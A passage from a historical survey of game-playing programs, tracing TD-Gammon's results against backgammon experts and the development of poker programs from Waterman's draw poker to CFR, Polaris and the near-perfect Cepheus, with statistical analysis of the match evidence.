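From version 2.0, the program also considered the opponent's reply. It first discarded plays that looked clearly worse. For each remaining play, it found the opponent's best reply to every possible roll and averaged the results, weighted by each roll's probability. This meant evaluating about 400 positions per play.

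The table gives the results against people. The last two columns give 95% margins of error in points per game. The first uses a standard deviation of 1 point per game, the lowest possible between equal players, and the second uses 3.

| Version and year | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game | Margin, deviation 1 | Margin, deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1991 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 | ±0.27 | ±0.82 |
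| 2.0, 1992 | Kit Woolsey, Joe Sylvester and other top players | 38 | −7 | −0.18 | ±0.32 | ±0.95 |
| 2.1, 1993 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 | ±0.31 | ±0.93 |
| Later version, 1998 | Malcolm Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 | ±0.20 | ±0.59 |

A standard deviation of 3 points per game is an assumption, but a realistic one for games with a doubling cube. In the 1998 match, TD-Gammon lost 32 points in a single game, which alone puts the standard deviation over the hundred games above 3.

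The steady rise in scores from −0.25 to −0.03 points per game does not by itself establish that the program improved. Even with a standard deviation of 1 point per game, the difference of 0.23 between the first and third results has a margin of error of 0.41. Over the three early sessions together, the program lost 21 points in 129 games, or 0.16 per game. If the standard deviation was 3, the margin of error is about 0.52. That rules out the loss of well over a point per game that was typical of commercial programs, but not quite the 0.66 lost by the best of them. The sample is also too small to distinguish an expert from a world champion.

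The opinions of people who played and studied the program are therefore better evidence than the scores. Robertie rated version 1.0 an advanced player with a decent chance of winning local and regional open tournaments. He trailed version 2.1 until the last of their 40 games, when he pulled ahead. He then judged it to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the world's best players. He also thought it would be the favourite against anyone in a long session, because it did not tire or grow careless. He still saw small errors in its endgames and doubling.

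Woolsey, ranked fifth in the world in 1992 and third when Tesauro wrote, studied dozens of the program's games, with rollouts of all the difficult moves. He concluded that its positional judgement was "far better than mine" and thought it especially good at deciding when to take risks. Woolsey kept an advantage in technical positions, such as bringing checkers home past an anchor, a point the opponent still holds in the player's home board, because a person can calculate odds there that the network could only estimate.

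Both men were comparing the program with themselves and their rivals, so they had little reason to overstate its strength. Still, neither was a disinterested judge, and Robertie also wrote about the program for backgammon players.

### Rollouts, and a change in the opening

TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This play, called slotting, leaves a blot on a point the player badly wants to hold. If the opponent misses it, the player can usually cover it next turn. The alternative is to split the two checkers that start at the far end of the board, using the 1 to move one from the 24 point to the 23.

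In 1992 Robertie published TD-Gammon's rollouts of these openings in the magazine *Inside Backgammon*, which favoured splitting. A few leading players tried it and had some notable tournament successes. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments, though slotting with a 2-1 revived somewhat around 2006.

A more striking case came from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double 4. He hit a blot with two checkers and used the other two 4s to make a blocking point. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon made the same hit but used the other two 4s to move its two checkers in the opponent's home board from the 21 point to the 17. Experts had regarded the 21 point as the better place for them. In a rollout, the program's play scored nearly a tenth of a point better than Sylvester's.

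These conclusions are only as good as the rollouts. Programs commonly play 1,296 games from a position, so that each of the 36 × 36 combinations of the first two rolls comes up once. If each game has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the evenly spread rolls remove no noise, the difference between two such rollouts has a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(2/1,296) = 0.077 points.

That is enough to confirm an improvement of a tenth of a point, but finer distinctions need longer rollouts.

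Playing more games does not remove a bias in the program itself. If the program handles one kind of position badly, its rollouts will undervalue every move that leads there. This was a reasonable worry in complicated defensive positions, but it is less of a worry for the opening plays, because human players tried the new move and kept it.

### The match of 1998 and the case for superhuman play

Version 3.0, in 1995, searched one ply deeper than version 2.1 but had the same amount of training. It gained an estimated 0.07 to 0.08 points per game, so a good part of the later improvement came from search. Version 3.0 won a 25-point match against Neil Kazaross, a leading American player.

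In July 1998, at a conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a later version of TD-Gammon with 160 hidden units played Malcolm Davis. Accounts of the match call Davis the world champion. He had been the eleventh-highest-rated player in the world when he faced version 1.0 in 1991. They played 100 games over three days to reduce the effect of luck, and Davis won by 8 points.

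In the sixteenth game, TD-Gammon redoubled the stakes to 8 when it should not have, and lost 32 points. The mistake reduced its equity by about 0.9 points. Even if that figure must be multiplied by the stake of 8, the average loss from the error was about 7 points, so most of the 32 came from the dice that followed. The program would have been 24 points ahead without that game, but leaving out only one side's worst game would be unfair.

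The rollouts are better evidence. Davis and the program's author each went through the games afterwards and reached similar conclusions. They thought TD-Gammon might have played at a superhuman level apart from the redouble, but they called this less than definitive. The table gives the average number of points per game that each player lost through errors, measured by rollouts of this match and of Robertie's earlier session.

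| Session | Player | Lost through moves | Lost through doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, 40 games | TD-Gammon 2.1 | 0.163 | 0.013 |
| 1993, 40 games | Bill Robertie | 0.188 | 0.081 |
| 1998, 100 games | TD-Gammon | 0.050 | no figure |
| 1998, 100 games | Malcolm Davis | 0.183 | no figure |

In 1993 the program's moves were only slightly better than Robertie's. Most of its advantage came from doubling, and 40 games contain few important doubling decisions, so one or two mistakes could account for it. By 1998 the program's moves were better than its opponent's by 0.133 points per game, or about 13 points over the match. The redouble lost it at most 0.07 points per game, averaged over the hundred games, so it was still ahead. Its other doubling errors could have narrowed the lead further.

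Robertie and Davis, playing five years apart, gave up almost the same amount through their moves. To match the 1998 program, another player would have had to give up less than a third as much. Someone who did not take part may have been better than either of them, but a difference that large between the best players in the world is hard to believe.

The strongest programs available to judge moves in 1998 had learned in much the same way as TD-Gammon, so the rollouts cannot rule out an error common to both. If the programs misjudged the same positions, the rollouts could count a correct play by Davis as a mistake. Woolsey's view that TD-Gammon was better in complex positions and weaker in technical ones is some protection against this, since he could check the technical positions by calculation.

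A match could settle the question in principle. If one side had an edge of 0.133 points per game, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the match would need about 2,000 games to have even a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. That would take two months of daily play at the pace of the Davis match.

### The programs that followed

IBM never sold TD-Gammon. Most players encountered its method, training a neural network by self-play, through the commercial programs JellyFish (1994) and Snowie (1998). With a strong program on a home computer, players could roll out their own positions instead of waiting for an expert to publish an answer.

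TD-Gammon and JellyFish had different playing styles. *The neural net backgammon programs* reports Woolsey's findings that TD-Gammon tended towards slow positional games and played long blockades better than JellyFish, while JellyFish attacked more and was better at it. The page speculates that a network that happens to play one type of position well will win more of those games in training, so its estimates for them rise and it steers towards them more often.

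All the leading programs had a similar weakness in technical positions. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) described one remedy, which was to replace the network's single estimate with a rollout during the game. The computer rolls out every possible move, with the original program making the later decisions, and plays the move with the best average result. The method needed a parallel computer, because even in 2001 a rollout took hours on a fast personal computer.

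The free GNU Backgammon and the commercial eXtreme Gammon later became standard tools for judging human play. GNU Backgammon's rating scale helps interpret the 1998 figures. If each side makes about 27 moves in a game, Davis gave up roughly 0.007 points per move and TD-Gammon 0.002. On the thresholds GNU Backgammon's developers adopted in 2003, Davis's moves fall in the expert range and TD-Gammon's at the very top of the world-class range. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out doubling and because programs count moves differently, but it shows how demanding the labels had become once programs set the standard.

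Later research tested whether other methods could learn backgammon at all, rather than aiming for strength. *The neural net backgammon programs* lists HC-Gammon, which learned by simple hill-climbing. In 2005, researchers used genetic programming, which breeds programs by selection and random variation. Their best player won 58% of its games against Pubeval, a standard benchmark.

### Dates for parity and superhuman play

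The best date for TD-Gammon's parity with the best human players is 1993, when version 2.1 lost to Robertie by a single point. The score is weak evidence, but Robertie's assessment, Woolsey's analysis and the rollouts all put the program at about the level of the best players. Tesauro (1994) made the same claim soon afterwards in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*. A date of 1991 would be too early, since Robertie estimated that version 1.0 lost 0.2 to 0.25 points per game to world-class players.

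The earliest well-supported date for superhuman play is 1998. The 1998 rollouts showed that the program had a large advantage over one of the best players in the world. Robertie believed that version 2.1 would be the favourite in a long session, which would allow an earlier date, but his forecast was based as much on human fatigue as on skill.

In January 2001, *The neural net backgammon programs* called the top programs world-class but described a program "unquestionably stronger than any human" as still to come. This makes the early 2000s the cautious date for superhuman play, although 1998 is more likely.

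## Poker programs from the 1970s to 2006: rules of thumb, opponent models and the first equilibrium players

By 1998, TD-Gammon had probably passed the best human backgammon players, but the best poker programs could reliably beat only casual players. Poker research was at least as old as backgammon research. Donald Waterman, a doctoral student at Stanford, tested a poker program against an experienced player in 1968, six years before Berliner began work on BKG.

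### Draw poker programs

Waterman's program played five-card draw. In his version, each player receives five private cards, bets, may replace up to three of them and bets again. In *Machine Learning of Heuristics* (1968), Waterman used the game to study how a computer could learn rules of thumb. He published the method in a journal as *Generalization learning techniques for automating the learning of heuristics* (1970).

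The program described each betting decision by seven quantities, including the value of its hand, the size of the pot, the number of cards the opponent had replaced, and an estimate of how easily it could bluff the opponent. It then went down a list of rules and followed the first one that matched. One rule was to make a large bluff with a poor hand if the pot was small and the opponent seemed likely to fold.

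Waterman wrote 28 betting rules by hand for one version of the program. Other versions started with a single rule, betting at random, and learned the rest. In one, a person corrected the program whenever it made a bad decision, and it ended up with 26 rules. In another, the hand-written program made the corrections, and the version it trained played almost as well with 19 rules.

A third version learned without a teacher. Once it had seen the opponent's cards, it used the rules of poker and a few general principles to work out which bet would have won it the most. But a player who folds never sees the opponent's cards, so the program could not find out whether a fold had been right. Waterman therefore made it call instead of folding during training. The method also judged each bet by the cards the opponent turned out to hold, so a sensible bluff counted as a mistake if the opponent happened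 to have a strong hand.

Waterman tested each version by having it play 25 deals against the same experienced player, then replay them at least a day later with the hands exchanged, an early use of duplicate deals. The version that bet at random won 71% less than the human, the version trained by a person won 6.8% less, and the hand-written version won slightly more. Fifty hands against one person are enough to distinguish a random bettor from a sensible one, but not to rank the better versions against the human.

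The record for poker can start in 1968, with a program that played at a roughly intermediate level, but only at draw poker. In *Computer Poker*, Billings (1995) considered five-card draw rather simple compared with Texas hold'em, and thought a program using ad hoc rules could play it fairly well without dealing with the fundamentals of poker.

Nicolas Findler worked on draw poker programs on and off for about twenty years. His first design left out the ante, a forced payment into the pot before the deal. With nothing in the pot to win, the best strategy is to fold everything except an unbeatable hand. The program also bet in exact proportion to the strength of its hand, so an attentive opponent could have worked out what it held.

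Findler later compared six kinds of fixed program with seven that learned, and the learning programs did better. But he rated them only against each other, and according to Billings he also gave ratings to five programs that he had not finished. His main interest was human thinking, and his 1977 progress report, *Studies in machine cognition using the game of poker*, was about how people make decisions under uncertainty and how machines could reach similar results. *Findler's Work*, a later review, concludes that he did not produce a strong player. His programs therefore can't be used to date when poker programs reached any level of human play.

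### ORAC

The poker writer and player Mike Caro made a much bolder claim for ORAC, his program for heads-up no-limit hold'em. It ran on a modified Apple II and read bar codes on its cards, so nobody had to look at them. In *Decades later, poker history repeats itself*, Caro (2008) wrote that ORAC "rolled over professional-level opponents in private tests in 1983" and won most of its matches against him. He did not name the professionals or say how many hands they played.

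ORAC's public matches at the 1984 World Series of Poker are better documented. It lost to Tom McEvoy, the reigning world champion, and split two matches with Doyle Brunson, who had won the title twice. McEvoy confirms in *World Series of Poker Memories* that he was lucky. On the last hand he bet heavily with an ace and a nine, and ORAC called with an ace and a queen. McEvoy had roughly a one-in-four chance of winning the hand, but a nine came and he won.

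ORAC lost its first match against Brunson on the opening hand. Caro expected Brunson to bluff early to test the computer, so he had programmed ORAC to call on that hand with any pair, or with ace-jack or better. It called with ace-jack and lost. In the second match, ORAC had two-thirds of the chips after an hour, when Brunson conceded for lack of time. Later that year, ORAC lost a televised challenge to the casino owner Bob Stupak. Caro puts the stake at $500,000, while Poker1's *Mike Caro complete biography* gives $250,000.

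A few all-in hands can decide matches of this kind. A program with a 40% chance of winning each match would still win at least one of three 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). ORAC's public record could therefore belong to anything from a fairly weak player to a world-class one, so the claim that it played at expert level depends on Caro's private tests. Caro was a respected judge of poker, but he was judging his own program. ORAC may have been the first expert-level poker program, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that programs reached that level in 1983.

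### Loki and Poki

Commercial programs were generally still poor in 1995. That year Darse Billings, a strong poker player at the University of Alberta, advised researchers to rely on calculation instead of imitating people, and to adopt limit hold'em as a common test. His group's program, first called Loki and later Poki, began playing on the internet in 1997.

The calculation started with *hand strength*, the chance that the program currently had the best hand. Suppose it holds a king and a queen, and the first three shared cards are a king, an eight and a three of different suits. The 47 unseen cards can form 1,081 two-card hands. Of these, 42 are better than the program's pair of kings, 6 are equal and 1,033 are worse. Counting ties as half, the hand strength against a random opponent is

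(1,033 + 3) / 1,081 = 0.958.

But an opponent who has stayed in is more likely to hold some hands than others, because players almost always keep a pair of aces and usually fold a seven and a two of different suits. The program therefore weighted every possible hand by how likely the opponent was to have played it this far. If the opponent would have folded half of the 1,033 worse hands and none of the others, the strength falls to 519.5/564.5 = 0.92.

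The second quantity was *hand potential*, the chance that a hand now behind would end up ahead. A player with four cards of one suit after the first three shared cards often has nothing yet. Nine of the 47 unseen cards complete a flush, and the chance that at least one of them arrives in the next two cards is

1 − (38/47 × 37/46) = 0.35.

Loki combined the two quantities as strength + (1 − strength) × potential. A hand with a present strength of 0.30 and a potential of 0.35 scored 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.545.

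Opponent modelling meant adjusting the weights to a particular person's betting. Suppose a fifth of an opponent's possible hands are strong, and the opponent raises with 80% of those. If the opponent also raises with 10% of weak hands, a raise indicates a strong hand 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08) = 67% of the time. If the opponent raises with 40% of weak hands, the figure is 33%. A program might therefore fold to a raise from the first opponent but call the same raise from the second.

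Later versions also simulated the betting. The program dealt the opponents cards according to the weights, played the hand to the end many times after a call and many times after a raise, and compared the average results. This resembles a rollout in backgammon, but the results also depend on the program's model of how its opponents bet, and running more simulations will not correct errors in that model.

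Poki won steadily online, which supports rating it as better than average. However, its opponents were generally weak and played for imaginary money, which gives people little reason to fold.

The program did far worse heads-up against good players, although it had not been designed for the two-player game. Billings beat it by more than 800 mbb/h, so it would have lost less by folding every hand. In Amii's *How AI Changed Poker* (2021), Neil Burch, a member of the Alberta group, recalls that knowledgeable players "crushed, absolutely smashed" the group's early programs.

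### Solving a smaller game

The group then tried to compute a strategy that no opponent could beat, instead of estimating what each opponent held and how that person played. *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (Billings, Burch and colleagues, 2003) described the resulting programs, called PsOpti, for "pseudo-optimal".

A small example shows how equations can produce a bluffing strategy. Two players have put 2 chips in the pot. The first is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing card and may bet 2 more chips. If the first player bets, the second must call or fold without knowing which card it is.

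- If the second player calls with probability c, a bluff earns 2(1 − c) − 2c on average. This is zero when c = ½. If the second player called less often, the first should always bluff, and if more often, never.
- If a fraction q of the first player's bets are bluffs, calling earns 4q − 2(1 − q). This is zero when q = ⅓. The first player always bets the winning card, so betting the losing card half the time makes one bet in three a bluff.

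These two frequencies form a Nash equilibrium. In a larger game, the probabilities at each decision depend on those at many others, so the program has to find them all together. *Linear programming* is a standard method for finding the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. In 1994 Daphne Koller and colleagues found a way to write a game in this form without the number of unknowns becoming unmanageable, but the method could handle only games with fewer than about a billion positions.

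Heads-up limit hold'em has about 10¹⁸. The Alberta group replaced it with several related games of about 10⁷ positions each, a reduction by a factor of 100 billion. Treating hands that differ only in their suits as the same is exact, but it shrinks the game by a factor of 24 at most. The rest had to come from cruder abstractions:

- **Fewer raises.** The researchers allowed three bets per player in each round instead of four. This made little difference to the strategies, but a limit of two changed them radically, so they kept three.
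- **Fewer rounds.** No model covered all four betting rounds. PsOpti1, the most successful version, used a published solution for the first round and separate models for the other three. These models ignored what the earlier betting revealed and treated every private hand as equally likely, although a player who has raised usually holds better cards than one who has not.
- **Fewer hands.** The models sorted all hands into six or seven groups, or "buckets", and played every hand in a bucket the same way. Most buckets went by strength, but one held weak hands with high potential, such as four cards to a flush. When the researchers added this bucket, most of the bluffs came from it. Such a hand can still win if the opponent calls.

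The small games used buckets in place of cards. With seven buckets for each player, there were 49 possible pairs, and a table gave the probability of moving from each pair to every other when the next card was dealt. Solving a model usually took less than a day. During play, the program found the bucket for its hand, looked up the probabilities of folding, calling and raising, and picked an action at random according to those probabilities.

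This strategy was close to an equilibrium of the small game but not necessarily of real poker, so Billings and colleagues tested it by playing. One result showed why such methods should not be judged by theory alone. PsOpti2 took account of the first-round betting and should have been the better program, but it lost to PsOpti1 by 90 mbb/h. The researchers later found programming errors and suspected that PsOpti2 grouped its starting hands badly.

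### What the equilibrium approach gained and gave up

The group compared PsOpti1 with Aadapti, a simple program that slowly learned its opponent's habits. Each match lasted at least 20,000 hands. The smaller bet in limit hold'em equals the big blind, so the results convert directly to mbb/h.

| Opponent | PsOpti1 | Aadapti |
|---|---|---|
| Poki | +47 | +550 |
| A program that always called | +546 | +905 |
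| A program that always raised | +635 | +2,615 |
| Each other | +251 | −251 |

PsOpti1 beat the learning program but won much less from weak opponents than that program did. An equilibrium strategy profits only when the other player makes an outright error. It takes no account of an opponent's habits, so it cannot adjust to exploit someone who raises every time.

More than 100 people also played the PsOpti programs on the group's website. The table combines the published results against PsOpti1 by level of player. The 95% margins of error are calculated from the group's figure of about 6 small bets for the typical variation in a single hand.

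| Players | Hands | Players' result, mbb/h | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five novices | 7,555 | −160 | ±135 |
| Two intermediate players | 16,766 | −44 | ±91 |
| Four experienced players | 7,502 | +8 | ±136 |
| Three masters | 3,866 | +194 | ±189 |
| Gautam Rao | 7,030 | +48 | ±140 |

The novices clearly lost and the masters probably had an edge. Billings, who knew how the program worked, played most of the masters' hands. PsOpti1 therefore seems to have played heads-up limit at a level somewhere between intermediate and expert. This was a large improvement on Poki.

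### The match with Gautam Rao

Rao, known online as "thecount", had won more than anyone else in the history of the oldest online poker game. He played 7,030 hands against PsOpti1 over several days. At one point he lost 300 small bets in fewer than 400 hands, partly through bad luck and partly, he thought, because he was playing below his best. After 3,700 hands he was 200 small bets behind, and he stopped to reconsider.

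Rao usually bet aggressively until his opponents folded, but PsOpti1 would call to the end with nothing better than a high card. That is foolish against most people but right against someone who bluffs constantly. Rao became less aggressive and won 600 small bets over the next 1,100 hands, though he credited some of that to good cards. He also knew that the program did not model its opponents, so he could probe for weaknesses in a predictable way without the program exploiting the pattern.

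Rao finished about 340 small bets ahead, a win rate of 48 mbb/h. The margin of error was 140 mbb/h, so his true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of just over 90 to a win of nearly 190. The match therefore cannot establish that PsOpti1 was his equal, and Billings and colleagues thought it was not. They estimated that a master who understood the program could win 200 mbb/h or more.

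They also concluded that a program would almost certainly need opponent modelling to surpass all human players. They reasoned that even the best players have weaknesses, and that a program that ignored those weaknesses might win by too little for anyone to notice in a session or a tournament. Rao agreed that the program needed opponent modelling, and told them it would "kill everyone" once they added it.

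But the same researchers saw how an equilibrium player might gain a small edge. Several of PsOpti's opponents became exasperated by its strange plays and lucky escapes, and then played worse. A perfect equilibrium player would never give back what people lost this way, so it might beat even the best of them in the long run. Later results favour this argument. Opponent modelling can increase a program's winnings, but a program can be superhuman without it. Cepheus, which came close to a perfect strategy for heads-up limit in 2015, does not model its opponents.

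### A regular competition

Until 2006, researchers mostly tested their programs against whichever people and programs they could find. Billings had suggested in 1995 that researchers agree on a common interface, have programs play thousands of hands at computer speed, and use duplicate deals. The annual computer poker competition put these ideas into practice. It began in 2006 at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where Davis had played TD-Gammon eight years earlier. The first competition was for heads-up limit, and a no-limit event with ten entries followed in 2007.

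The competition was the first regular measure of progress in computer poker, because a new program could play its best rivals every year. But it ranked programs only against each other, so researchers still had to arrange separate matches against professionals to see how the programs compared with people.

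## Limit hold'em from 2007 to 2015: from beating professionals to a near-perfect strategy

The Alberta group built PsOpti from small models of hold'em because linear programming could not handle anything larger. Linear programming needs memory that grows with the square of the number of decisions in the game. In 2007 the group published *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, in which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method whose memory use grows only in proportion to that number. CFR became the most widely used method in the annual computer poker competition, and a variant of it eventually came very close to solving heads-up limit hold'em.

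### Regret matching

CFR builds on a simple rule called regret matching, which *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) credits to Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. A player's *regret* for an action is how much more that action would have earned than the one the player chose.

Suppose you play rock in rock-paper-scissors and lose to paper, for a score of −1. Rock's regret is 0 because it is the action you played. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. The rule is to play each action next time with a probability proportional to its total regret so far. The three regrets add up to 3, so the next probabilities are 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors.

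If you then play scissors and lose to rock, the new regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, so you next play rock with probability 1/6, paper with probability 1/2 and scissors with probability 1/3. Actions with negative totals get no weight, and if no total is positive, you choose at random.

The mix at any one moment can be a bad strategy. After the first game you never play rock, so an opponent who knew this could win an average of a third of a point per game by playing either rock or scissors. The mixes keep changing with the totals, but their average settles.

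### Why the average approaches an equilibrium

Suppose two players use regret matching against each other for many games, and the first wins an average of g points per game, so the second averages −g. Regret matching guarantees that each player's regret per game shrinks towards zero, so after enough games both players' regret per game is below a small number ε.

Because the first player's regret is low, no fixed strategy would have earned more than g + ε against the mixes the second player used. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against a series of mixes as it does against their average. So no strategy earns more than g + ε against the second player's average strategy.

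By the same reasoning, the second player can earn at most −g + ε against the first player's average strategy, so that strategy earns the first player at least g − ε whatever the second player does. If both use their average strategies, the first player gets at least g − ε and could get at most g + ε by switching. The first player can therefore gain no more than 2ε, and the same limit applies to the second player. The two average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the 2ε limit shrinks as the players continue.

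This argument works only for two players with opposite interests, where whatever one fails to win goes to the other. With three players, it could go to the third. Convergence can also be slow. The limit that Zinkevich and colleagues proved falls with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games.

### Regret at each decision

In poker, a complete plan must cover every combination of cards and bets, and there are far too many plans to keep a regret for each. Even Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards and 288 decision points, has more than 10⁸⁶ plans. CFR instead keeps a regret for each action at each decision point. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets at these points, so a program can reduce the regret at each point separately.

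A decision point consists of what the player can see: their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. The program calculates what each action would earn on average against the hands the opponent might hold, if both players then followed their current strategies. It subtracts what its current mix of actions would earn, then multiplies the difference by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that point.

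Suppose the player currently folds half the time and calls the other half. Folding loses 1 big blind and calling wins 1, so the mix is worth 0 and the regrets are −1 and +1. If the cards and the opponent's choices lead to this decision in 1% of hands, the program adds −0.01 to the total for folding and +0.01 to the total for calling, so common situations affect the totals more than rare ones.

The 1% is the chance of reaching the decision if the player had been trying to get there, which is what "counterfactual" refers to. It leaves out the probabilities of the player's own earlier choices. If it included them, a program that had stopped making a certain raise would never improve its play after that raise, and might never discover that the raise was good.

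The first large test used ten groups of hands per betting round and kept all four rounds and all the permitted bets. This model had 1.65 × 10¹² positions, over 100,000 times as many as one of PsOpti's models. The program made two billion passes in less than 14 days on four processors, dealing a random set of cards each time instead of going through every possible deal. The best possible opponent within the model could win only 2.2 mbb/h against the resulting strategy. No one could yet compute the corresponding figure for real hold'em.

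### Polaris against the professionals

The Alberta group used CFR to build Polaris, which played two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, in Vancouver on 23 and 24 July 2007. The two sides played four duplicate matches of 500 deals each. One man played on stage and the other in a hotel room, each against a separate copy of Polaris, and each man held the cards that Polaris held against the other. A side had to finish more than 25 small bets ahead to win a match.

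The first match was a draw, Polaris won the second, and the humans won the last two. They finished $395 ahead overall at stakes of $10 and $20, or 39.5 small bets. In the second match Eslami lost 249.5 small bets while Laak won 157. Most of that difference was luck, which the duplicate format cancelled out when the organisers added the two players' scores. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports no statistically significant difference between the teams.

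In the one match it won against Laak and Eslami, Polaris used a deliberately aggressive strategy. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) reports that the two players found this strategy much harder to play against than the program's approximate equilibrium, although the equilibrium strategy used a card model four times as large. The researchers had made the aggressive strategies by running CFR on games with altered payoffs. They trained one version as if every pot it won were 7% larger.

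For a rematch in 2008, the group gave Polaris five strategies, four of them aggressive. During play, the program switched to whichever seemed to suit the opponent. This was a limited form of the opponent modelling that Billings and colleagues had thought necessary. Polaris played seven specialists in heads-up limit, including Matt Hawrilenko, whom many other professionals considered the best in the world at the game. The first two matches were online, and the other four were in Las Vegas from 3 to 6 July. Each match again lasted 500 deals. The table gives the results from the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition*.

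| Match | Opponents | Polaris's score, small bets | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online 1 | Matt Hawrilenko, IJay Palansky | −25.5 | Humans |
| Online 2 | Nick Grudzien, Kyle Hendon | +120 | Polaris |
| Live 1 | Nick Grudzien, Kyle Hendon | +5 | Draw |
| Live 2 | Rich McRoberts, Victor Acosta | −50 | Humans |
| Live 3 | Mark Newhouse, IJay Palansky | +56 | Polaris |
| Live 4 | Matt Hawrilenko, IJay Palansky | +89.5 | Polaris |

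Polaris won three matches, lost two and drew one, which made it the first program to beat professionals in a meaningful poker match. Its margin was not statistically significant, although *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes the result as a statistical defeat of the humans. Polaris finished 195 small bets ahead over 3,000 deals, each played at two tables, which is 32.5 mbb/h. Johanson puts the standard deviation of a duplicate deal at about 1,800 mbb, so the standard error is 1,800/√3,000, or about 33. A program no better than its opponents would do at least this well about one time in six.

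Eight years later, Johanson reanalysed both events and produced stronger evidence. He corrected for the luck of the cards and used Polaris's known strategy to estimate how it would have done with other private cards. These corrections cut the standard deviation by roughly two-thirds. Combining his match-by-match results gives the following averages, with 95% margins of error.

| Event | Polaris's actual result, mbb/h | Corrected result, mbb/h |
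|---|---|---|
| 2007 | −10 (± 79) | +52 (± 27) |
| 2008 | +33 (± 64) | +61 (± 27) |

The corrected figure for 2008 leaves out the first online match because a technical error erased the record of which strategy Polaris used on each hand. By these figures, Polaris was already the better player in the 2007 event, even though it lost.

Johanson, who had worked on Polaris, turned to this method after a simpler correction failed to give a significant result. Trying several methods makes a lucky finding more likely, but both corrected averages are nearly four standard errors or more above zero, which is too far for a second or third attempt to explain. There is therefore good evidence that Polaris outplayed these professionals, though it depends on the correction and not on the money won.

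### Computing the worst case

Until 2011, researchers could not measure how much a hold'em program would lose to its best possible opponent. The obvious method visits every position in the game once. At three billion positions a second, heads-up limit would take ten years. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced this to about a day by combining four savings:

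- They organised the calculation around what a spectator would see, meaning the shared cards and the bets. The program's chance of holding each hand then had to be looked up only once for each such situation, instead of again for each of the opponent's 1,326 possible hands. They estimated that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
- At the end of a hand, they sorted all the possible holdings by strength. Moving up the sorted list gives the total probability of weaker and stronger hands without comparing every pair. They then corrected for hands that would use the same card twice. This part ran 7.7 times faster.
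- They treated situations that differed only in the names of the suits as one, which made the game tree 21.5 times smaller.
- They split the work into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each, and ran them on 72 processors.

The result is exact apart from rounding, but the calculation requires a player's complete strategy, so it cannot measure a human's exploitability.

The equilibrium strategy in the 2008 version of Polaris could lose 235 milli-big-blinds per hand (mbb/h), nearly a third of the 750 a player loses by folding every hand. Professionals aim to win about 50 from weaker opponents, so a program could beat some of the best players in the world and still have weaknesses worth several times a professional's normal profit. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent would be unlikely to find weaknesses of this size without knowing the whole strategy in advance.

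Match results had given little sign of this. In the 2010 competition, four programs lost to the top-ranked entry, Rockhopper, by less than 10 mbb/h each, yet the exploitability of the five programs ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/h. The most exploitable, PULPO, won the event that rewarded the largest total winnings. It traded protection against a perfect opponent for larger winnings from weak ones.

The calculation also revealed a flaw in the usual way of building programs. The longer CFR ran on a small model of hold'em, the better its strategy became within that model. In real hold'em, the strategy improved quickly at first and then slowly became more exploitable, because it was fitting features of the model that the real game did not share.

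### A curve of progress

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the exploitability of a series of Alberta programs and their average loss to Cepheus, the group's near-perfect program of 2015. The table shows both measures in mbb/h. Polaris and Hyperborean, the group's competition entry, came from the same research.

| Year | Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
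|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | PsOpti4 | no figure | 75 (± 24) |
| 2007 | Hyperborean | 298 | 27 (± 3) |
| 2007 | Polaris | 276 | 26 (± 3) |
| 2008 | Hyperborean | 267 | 23 (± 3) |
| 2008 | Polaris | 235 | 22 (± 3) |
| 2009 | Hyperborean | 441 | 19 (± 3) |
| 2010 | Hyperborean | 135 | 11 (± 3) |
| 2011 | Hyperborean | 106 | 8 (± 2) |
| 2012 | CFR-BR | 37 | 9 (± 3) |
| 2014 | Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

This is the closest thing poker has to a curve of chess ratings. It covers one research group's programs, which were among the strongest each year but did not win every event. PsOpti4 has no exploitability figure because it played too slowly for the calculation.

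The loss to Cepheus is more like a rating, because it reflects the mistakes a program makes in ordinary play against a strong opponent. It fell steadily from 2007 to 2011, halving a little more often than every two and a half years. Exploitability rose sharply in 2009, when the group solved its model in separate fragments. Solving it this way let the researchers use a much finer model, and the program played better against Cepheus, but there was no guarantee that the fragments would combine into a safe strategy.

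In 2012, CFR-BR used the same model of the cards as the previous year's Hyperborean but searched directly for the strategy with the lowest exploitability in real hold'em. This cut exploitability from 106 to 37, with no clear change in the loss to Cepheus. By then, reducing worst-case losses further made almost no difference in an ordinary match.

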